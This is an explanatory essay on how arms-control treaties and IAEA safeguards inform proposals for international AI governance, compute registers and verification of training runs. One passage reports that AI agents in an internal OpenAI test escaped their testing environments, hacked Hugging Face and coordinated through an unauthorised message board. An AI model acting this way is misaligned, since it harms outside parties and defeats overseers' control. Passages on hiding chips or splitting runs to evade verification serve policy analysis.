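# Arms-Control Ideas in AI Governance and the Treaty Record Behind Them

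## Arms-control treaties, frontier AI and the charge of reinvention

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold, test or use. The main treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and most date from the Cold War or the decade after it. AI governance is a much younger field that deals with the laws, institutions and technical checks that might keep artificial intelligence safe. Since 2023, AI companies, researchers and campaigners have proposed an international inspectorate for AI, checks on computing power, and "red lines", which are capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI that they want never to allow. States have already tried closely similar measures in arms-control treaties, so some critics accuse AI governance of reinventing arms control while ignoring how those treaties fared.

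### The treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Its text, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition. These five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them and accepts inspection of its civilian nuclear material. All members keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the text sets no deadline. Members review the treaty every five years and, by custom, adopt a final document only if no participating state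 objects.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Governments founded it in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that it stays peaceful. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements to draw lessons for AI, describes how the agency reaches decisions. Inspectors report their findings to a Board of Governors with 35 member states. Thirteen seats belong to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. The Board can decide by majority vote. The agency has no power to punish anyone, but the Board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

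The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), concluded in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapon for everybody. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Hague-based Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), modelled on the IAEA, oversees the destruction, inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged use. A member that suspects another can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection". The OPCW's 193 member states elect an Executive Council of 41, which can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

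The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans all members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Members share information voluntarily, consult one another when they suspect a breach, and hold review conferences that decide by consensus. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member, and defectors revealed it, as Wasil and colleagues recount. States negotiated a protocol from 1995 to 2001 that would have added verification, but never adopted it.

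Washington and Moscow also made treaties with each other that had no independent inspectorate, so each side checked the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, took effect in 1994 and cut long-range nuclear forces. Each side monitored the other mostly by satellite and agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Inspectors also made routine and short-notice visits. At certain facilities they were present around the clock and could look inside any vehicle or container large enough to hold an item limited by the treaty. New START followed in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It dropped the permanent presence at missile factories and relied more on periodic inspections and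 data exchanges. A joint commission of American and Russian officials handled disputes in confidence and could settle them only if both sides agreed.

### Safeguards and arms-control verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The nuclear field has two main forms. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), an essay by the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda, written with James McKeon, distinguishes them by where the checking happens.

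The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* defines safeguards as technical measures by which the agency seeks to verify independently that a state is not misusing nuclear facilities or diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. Inspectors examine legal activity inside the state. A reactor or enrichment plant may run for as long as its owner likes, provided the material stays in civilian hands, and the inspectors' job is to detect the diversion of a militarily significant quantity in time. The IAEA says the aim is deterrence, because a government that expects early detection has less reason to attempt misuse or diversion. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states.

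Arms-control verification takes place between states. It usually covers the weapons themselves, and the inspector is often a rival with weapons of its own. Each side wants to know whether the other has stayed under an agreed number, scrapped a type of missile or refrained from testing. The methods vary. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty worked at very close quarters, whereas the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detects explosions from a distance.

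The two also place the burden differently. The NPT obliges only the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, while START inspections bound both parties equally. Panda and McKeon complain that AI thinkers who borrow from the nuclear field often treat the two forms as one. The mistake is easy to make because the likely AI agreements have features of both. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses a test case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a certain size. The bargain is between rivals, as in START, but the records come from private laboratories and cloud companies doing lawful business, as in safeguards. The OPCW already combines both forms, since it has watched governments destroy arsenals and also inspects civilian chemical plants. Still, an AI proposal that copies only the IAEA adopts a system built for states that have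 given up the forbidden activity, and neither the United States nor China has given up frontier AI.

### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. To train a model, a developer feeds it vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power used to train a model or to run it for users. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

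Regulators are drawn to compute because little else about AI is easy to count. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI is a poor fit for treaties on things that states can define, limit and monitor, because its largest effects may come through the systems it changes. A finished model is a file that is easy to copy, but training it can require a lot of hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concentrates on AI development that relies on thousands of highly specialised chips. These chips are housed in data centres, which Daley points out are visible physical infrastructure, as are their power supplies. Once inspectors know where a site is, an agreement could require its operator to provide logs of how it has used the machines. A further step would be chips that give cryptographic proof of how they were used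 without revealing the details of the training, which may be commercial or state secrets.

Measuring compute has limits because it shows how much calculation went into a model but little about what people will do with it. Shaw and colleagues hold that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and what decisions it may influence. Public release makes control harder. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of nuclear comparisons in AI policy, notes that the harm from a model can come downstream, when malicious users put it to work at scale. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing comparable in the nuclear world to giving the public a powerful tool that its users can improve. Declaring a training run does not control most of the danger in the way that guarding plutonium does.

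### Arms control in 2026

People working on AI governance are turning to arms control while arms control is in decline. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, records that the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, although both governments said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

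In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe those limits for one more year after the treaty ran out, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, apparently did not respond before the deadline. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The same day, Trump called for work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The two largest nuclear powers face no binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in decades.

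At the time, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* expressed some optimism because of reports that the two governments would keep talking. By December there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no arms-control talks and set no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin himself said their statement set no ambitious goals. Trump wants the next treaty to include China, which has less reason to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000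 each for the United States and Russia.

The treaties with wider membership are under strain as well. The 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had already struck every mention of AI from the draft. In February the IAEA (2026) stopped all on-site inspections in Iran because of the war there. By its June board meeting it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. Uppsala University (2026) finds that independently verified agreements, of which states made 17 in the 1990s, have been in decline for thirty years, and calculates that nearly 40 per cent of all arms-control agreements have no oversight.

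Much of the treaty record that AI governance is accused of ignoring is a record of failure, and a mechanism's inclusion in a treaty does not prove that it worked. START inspections worked for years, then stopped when relations between the United States and Russia broke down. Panda and McKeon conclude that domestic and international politics have obstructed nuclear verification more than any lack of technology, and they expect the same with AI. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that rebuilding the treaty system of the superpower era is unlikely to work among three nuclear peers. It suggests that agreements on AI's role in nuclear weapons might have better prospects than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons.

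### Three claims in one charge

"AI governance reinvented arms control" sounds like a single accusation. It contains three claims:

1. AI proposals resemble mechanisms that arms-control treaties had already tried.
2. The people who made the proposals did not consult the treaty record.
3. AI governance lost something useful as a result.

Any of these can be true while another is false. Resemblance is the easiest to examine, because a proposal can be compared with a treaty on who inspects, what they may see and who decides. A shared name can still mislead, as the confusion between safeguards and arms-control verification shows. Resemblance also does not establish ignorance of the treaty. Gibbons describes people in AI governance openly looking to the NPT and the IAEA for ideas, which is deliberate borrowing rather than reinvention.

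Whether the proposers consulted the treaty record may vary between a chief executive who mentions the IAEA in an interview, a campaigner drafting a list of red lines and a scholar writing a paper. Wasil and colleagues clearly did consult it. Shaw and colleagues see no standing forum in which AI developers, governments and weapons experts can compare what they know. The lack of a forum is a real gap, but it is only weak evidence for the charge of reinvention because proposers could have read the record without one.

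The claim that lessons have been lost is the hardest to prove, because it requires a lesson that is in the treaty record, applies to AI, and is missing from AI proposals. Daley offers a candidate from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground, which gave assurance but also created openings for spying. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept; no technical expert had worked them out. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Designers of AI verification who put all their effort into better instruments could run into the same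 trouble, and Daley thinks they should study the episode.

Some of the treaty record may not apply to AI at all, in which case nobody lost much by skipping it. Daley borrows methods of reasoning from arms control but is wary of its strategic logic, because some nuclear treaties rested on rough equality and shared vulnerability, and a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly provides neither. A plan for an AI treaty organisation from Uppsala University (2026) draws on decades of inspection practice but concludes that it is insufficient for monitoring AI. The following sections test the three claims against one idea at a time, beginning with the proposal for an "IAEA for AI".

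## The proposal for an "IAEA for AI"

The best-known version of this proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023 by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. They expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely a company deployed a system, and set the level of security around it.

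The three founders wanted to introduce this in stages. Companies would begin by voluntarily adopting some of the rules that a future agency might impose, and individual countries would then put them into law. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The agency would concentrate on threats to human survival and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed an agency of this kind. Afina and Lewis (2023) noted his support that June in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, but argued against the idea. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July. China said there that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial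 intelligence*. Governments have not created the agency.

AI executives repeatedly made the comparison. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) mentions an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as a guide for an international AI institution. In February 2026, Altman told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that an organisation similar to the IAEA could coordinate the effort, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026).

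Coordination is a milder role than the one Altman described in 2023, and the proposals that followed were also milder. In July 2026 Altman called in the *Financial Times* for a US-led forum that would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports. On 23 September he briefed the Security Council at what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common ways to test capabilities, assess risks and preserve human oversight, so that countries could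 compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted incidents reported rapidly. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives a similar list, which does not include an inspectorate.

A week earlier, one of the candidates to succeed Guterres had made a more dramatic appeal, calling for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) adds the candidate's warning that a third world war would also be fought with AI. The demand is ambiguous because a government that accepted it could be agreeing to an NPT-style ban for most countries or only to inspections of civilian work.

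### Different bodies under one name

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" have at least four kinds of organisation in mind. One is an inspectorate, which visits sites and checks whether their owners have told the truth. This is the IAEA's best-known work. At the Security Council meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closest to asking for an inspectorate. Xinhua reports that he proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI and check one another's commitments.

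A licensing authority has more power, since a developer needs its permission to go ahead. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier AI at the same meeting. The IAEA does not license nuclear power stations. National regulators do, and the agency's safety standards are mostly advice to them. OpenAI's founders wanted their proposed authority to be able to restrict deployment, a power the IAEA has never had over reactors.

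Standard-setting requires less of governments. Engineers and officials agree on how to measure a danger, and each country enforces the resulting standards at home. Altman's 2026 proposals are mostly of this kind. OpenAI has since committed to advocating "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk, and deciding when development should slow or stop. Such approaches could leave every decision with national authorities.

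The fourth body is a joint research centre, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. OpenAI's founders also raised this option in their 2023 post, suggesting that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts could join. Their alternative was an agreement, backed by the new agency's power, to cap how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Unlike an inspectorate, which would monitor existing developers, a joint centre would change who builds the technology.

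Afina and Lewis prefer a fifth model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence but does not regulate anyone. The UN has already moved in this direction with the panel that Bengio co-chairs.

### How IAEA safeguards work

Of these functions, the IAEA has the longest record in inspection. Under a safeguards agreement, a state first tells the agency what nuclear material it has and how its facilities are designed. Each facility forms one or more "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) describes a central document in this system, the physical inventory listing, which itemises all the nuclear material in an area by type, quantity, form and location, and notes changes since the last report.

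Material accountancy tests these declarations much as an auditor tests a company's stock. The basic sum is:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 350, it should have 450 left. If the operator finds only 447, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or they may never have existed, since every measurement has some error. In a large plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, measuring to within 1 per cent leaves an uncertainty of about 80 kilograms.

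The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, more than the roughly 6 in the Nagasaki bomb because the agency allows for losses in manufacturing. The uncertainty at the large plant is therefore ten significant quantities, so inspectors there cannot rely on the yearly sum and need more frequent balances and other checks.

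The agency also sets a target for how soon it should detect a diversion. It works from an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. Plutonium metal might take only a week or so, while plutonium in spent reactor fuel takes one to three months because a chemical plant must first separate it. The standard targets are:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
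|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors use these numbers to schedule their checks and decide how thorough to be. They compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count items, and weigh or measure a random sample. They send some samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. Between visits, cameras monitor places such as storage ponds, and tamper-evident seals close containers that nobody should open. If a seal is intact, the inspectors can trust their last measurement, so seals and cameras save them much repeated work.

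Analysts in Vienna then combine everything in a "state evaluation" roughly once a year. Krawec divides their evidence into what the state reports, what the agency collects itself, and other information such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The analysts check each stream against the others, so a state that wants to cheat has to keep its accounts, buildings and published research consistent.

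### Iraq and the growth of the agency's powers

Safeguards did not always work like this. Through the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War the Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Part of it had run at Tuwaitha itself, in undeclared buildings. The inspectors' earlier accounting of the declared material had been correct, but Iraq had not declared most of its weapons work.

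The agency already had the right to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site but had never done so. In practice, inspectors kept to agreed points in declared facilities and had few means of learning whether there was anything to look for elsewhere. Afina and Lewis consider the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful overall, but name Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception.

The remedy took six years. The agency first used its existing powers more aggressively, and in 1997 its Board approved the model Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can swab for particles that a hidden enrichment programme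 would leave behind. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but the agency cannot impose it on the rest.

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol forty years after its founding. Its first safeguards system, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The agency extended the system to larger reactors in the mid-1960s, and then to plants that process nuclear fuel. Inspection of all the nuclear material in a country became standard only after the NPT came into force in 1970. Each extension followed a new bargain between governments or, in the case of Iraq, an embarrassing inspection failure.

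This history suggests two problems with the AI proposal. OpenAI's founders described an agency with strong powers of inspection and restriction, and they thought AI might surpass most experts within a decade. If an AI agency matured at the IAEA's pace, it would still be extending its remit to larger facilities by then. Their plan to start with voluntary steps by companies resembles the way the IAEA grew, but the post doesn't explain how the agency would gain its later powers in time. The post also concentrates on inspecting known projects, and an agency that could inspect only declared AI developers would have the weakness that Iraq exploited.

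### Which tools have an AI counterpart

Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one and looks for equivalents in two areas, model development and the compute behind it. The study leaves aside whether the world should have an IAEA for AI. For each tool, Krawec asks how hard the technology would be, whether countries would have to act together, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. The study's three worked examples have very different prospects.

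The most promising is the IAEA's Open Source Information System. Software searches news, government publications, journals and social media for keywords on nuclear technology and refreshes the collection twice a day. It labels each item by country and facility, and an AI model ranks how relevant the item is to safeguards. Analysts then correct the labels, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could gather model releases, patents, company disclosures and chip shipments. Krawec rates its feasibility high because independent researchers could build it from public information without anyone's permission.

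Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can report to the IAEA more often than their agreements require and on more subjects, such as trade in uranium ore. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add reports of misuse, outside audits and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The weakness is that the companies decide what to disclose.

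Krawec gives the AI counterpart of the physical inventory listing a low rating. Developers or data-centre operators would list all their hardware, including memory and cooling systems, and submit the list confidentially to a central authority. The idea is sound in principle, but it needs an authority that can compel companies to answer. Unlike the two easier tools, the hardware inventory, which comes closest to the core of safeguards, could not function without an international agency. A campaign for an "IAEA for AI" could therefore produce useful tools long before it created a body with the IAEA's authority.

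Inspectors would learn less from even a complete hardware inventory than they do from a plutonium inventory. If someone removes plutonium from a store, the inventory shows a shortfall, but someone can copy a trained model without moving the original file or any chips. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to account for what the chips had done over time, which is the aim of the compute checks examined in the next section. Seals and cameras could plausibly show that nobody had moved or replaced the machines in a data centre between visits, but a seal on a rack of chips would not show what the chips had calculated.

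Other IAEA tools have no direct counterpart for AI. Many of the agency's methods measure nuclear material, as Krawec acknowledges, and a model emits no radiation and leaves no particles for inspectors to sample. The nearest substitute may be to look for the building that houses the computers. Krawec suggests research into estimating a data centre's energy use from satellite radar and thermal images. This might reveal a large undeclared site, but it could not show what the owner was training there.

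The AI proposals also lack an equivalent of the significant quantity. OpenAI's founders wanted a threshold of capability or compute but did not say where it should lie. Eight kilograms of plutonium has remained a usable figure for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. A compute threshold can go out of date, since better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. It is even harder to find an equivalent for the time allowed for detection. A state that diverts spent fuel needs months to make a weapon, which gives inspectors time to raise the alarm. A company that has finished training a dangerous model can use it the same day, so inspectors would have to catch the problem before or during training.

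### Objections and replies

Afina and Lewis's main technical objection is that AI is easy to copy. Nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI is software, and they consider it difficult or impossible to contain, especially when developers release models openly. AI Frontiers extends the objection to AI's physical inputs. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, and for now one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates their manufacture with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

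The best reply is that safeguards do not depend on keeping a technology scarce. Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", but that describes the suppliers' export controls better than the inspections. The IAEA checks how countries use the uranium and reactors they already have. AI inspectors could in principle visit a Chinese data centre full of Chinese chips. The objection is still partly right, because inspectors could more easily work out who might be running a secret site if chips were scarce. It is strongest after a developer publishes a model or someone steals it, because inspectors cannot recall the copies.

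Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI is too general for a nuclear-style regime. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are by far the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics, while AI goes into almost everything. AI's strategic value is also a matter of degree, whereas even an old and crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen existing bodies and draw on models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Afina and Lewis also like the FDA model and imagine companies releasing AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments.

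OpenAI's founders had anticipated part of this objection by exempting everything below their threshold. Horowitz and Kahn consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea, but they also concede that it might give its creator a lasting advantage and so have the all-or-nothing value of a bomb. The 2023 proposal was written for that case. The FDA model has a problem too, because it concentrates on what companies put on the market. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, a swarm of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their testing environments and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A regulator who waited for a product launch would have acted too late.

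Private utilities run many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects. Their governments sign the agreements and use domestic law to make the companies cooperate. This weakens another common objection, that the IAEA deals with governments while private companies build frontier AI. The location of those companies is a greater difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and China is the main rival of the United States in AI. Both countries are nuclear-weapon states, so they accept safeguards only voluntarily and choose which civilian facilities to open. An AI agency would need thorough inspections in the countries where the IAEA has the least right to demand them.

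Neither government shows much sign of agreeing to that. In 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the fear of nuclear war concrete, whereas hard evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk was lacking. The evidence of dangerous behaviour has grown since, and several governments have changed their tone. At the September meeting the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must regulate AI as it had the atom, and Britain's Ed Miliband said of the AI executives' warnings that "they are right" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global structure. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call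 for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forcing countries to take sides and urged them to promote open-source models, which would make it harder for an inspectorate to oversee frontier AI. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the meeting.

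Supporters of an agency can answer that the IAEA's founders did not trust one another either. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on the far more ambitious Baruch Plan of 1946, and the agency they helped create a decade later began with little power. They strengthened it as they found a common interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. Amodei's proposals to the Council would allow a similar start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Center on International Cooperation also points to a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

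## Verifying limits on computing power

Even under a narrow deal, the United States and China would each want to know whether the other was complying. Most proposals for checking compliance begin with chips, because inspectors can learn so little from a model itself. Techniques for looking inside a model can't yet reliably prove much to an outsider. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations science brief, says that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for the developers, and that compute is one of the most promising things to check instead.

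### From counting chips to sending inspectors

The usual scheme starts with a register of advanced AI chips. Only a few companies make these chips, so an agreement could oblige them to record each chip's serial number and buyer. Owners would then report where each chip is and when they sell or scrap it. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers three ways a state could cheat: diverting chips to undeclared places, running an undeclared data centre, or tampering with chips at a site that inspectors already know about.

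Developers would also declare in advance any training run above a FLOP threshold set by the parties. Domestic law already contains such thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission. California's frontier AI law uses 10^26. So did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That order also covered any single cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. All these rules depend heavily on companies' own reports.

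During a run, the data centre's operator would log which chips worked on which job and for how long, perhaps with cryptographic proof from the chips themselves. Analysts would then compare the logs with the register and the declarations. The sum is much like the one IAEA inspectors do for plutonium:

Compute unaccounted for = what the registered chips could have done − declared training − other logged work − idle time

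Even a small gap in a site's logs could hide a large training run. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. In a year the site can perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. If the logs leave 5 per cent of that unexplained, the gap is about 6×10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model well above the European threshold. An operator could create that gap by secretly diverting 5,000 chips all year. Analysts would therefore also want evidence from outside the logs, such as electricity use and satellite images.

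Inspectors come last, and they can check a register by sampling a small part of it. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing from their racks, inspectors who look for 300 listed chips chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, even if the register lists millions. But sampling covers only listed chips, so inspectors could miss an unregistered data centre, as the IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared buildings.

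### Daley's US-China agreement

Daley's test case, the US-China agreement on declaring large training runs, combines these parts. It would ban any undeclared or unmonitored run above the threshold but set no cap, so either country could train as large a model as it liked, provided the other had warning. Daley admits that warning is a weaker bargain than a cap, but it reduces the harm from surprise and lets both sides continue developing AI.

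National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could request managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Because a developer can copy a finished model immediately, Daley wants monitoring during training and a fast way for inspectors to challenge a suspicious run.

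Daley doesn't predict that they would sign. The bargain makes sense if both expect development to continue and neither thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly. Having to catch up in an emergency must also be worse than giving up secrecy. If a large enough lead in AI were decisive, warning would help the country behind and hurt the one ahead, so the leader would have no reason to join. A real agreement would also need to include other countries that host chips and cloud services.

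### How many hidden chips are enough

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of how complete the register would have to be. Take a chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, which is what an H100 manages at about 40 per cent of its top speed. In one day it performs:

4×10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5×10^19 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. If 10 million such chips exist and the register is 99 per cent complete, 100,000 of them are unregistered, which is enough for the whole run.

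Ten million is a low figure. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips together already matched more than 15 million H100s. With 15 million, the missing 1 per cent could finish the run in 19 days. Lower thresholds are harder still to police:

| Size of training run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Share of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
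| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 100,000 | 1% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |

Setting the limit low for safety's sake makes it harder to verify, because with every tenfold cut in the threshold, a cheat has to hide only a tenth as many chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake early because nobody knows where the edge is.

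The calculation makes cheating look easier than it would be, though. Most of the missing 1 per cent would probably be scattered among owners who had lost track of a few chips, scrapped them or bought them from smugglers. A secret run needs its chips under one authority, with fast connections between them and engineers who can keep them working. A cluster of 100,000 H100s also draws something like 150 megawatts and needs a lot of cooling. An incomplete register is most dangerous when a government has built up a hidden stock.

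Such a government might avoid a single large site by spreading the run across several companies or countries. Daley treats this as a separate problem from a secret cluster. Inspectors might know about every building involved and still fail to see that the jobs inside them belonged to one run. Better training methods would also help a cheat, and they make any compute threshold go out of date. If a new method halved the compute required, the illustrative run would need only 50,000 chips for 29 days. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, but only as a warning sign that the parties would have to keep revising.

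The parties would also have to agree on what to count. Panda and McKeon warn AI researchers that definitions and mechanics are annoying and critical. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so "10^26 operations" is ambiguous until the parties specify the number format. They must also decide whether later rounds of training count towards the original run. Nuclear negotiators sometimes chose a rule that was easy to check over one that was accurate. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

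### What Amodei's pacing plan would require

Verification became more pressing in 2026 because AI executives began to ask for limits. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a certain level of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed pacing in three steps that need not come strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

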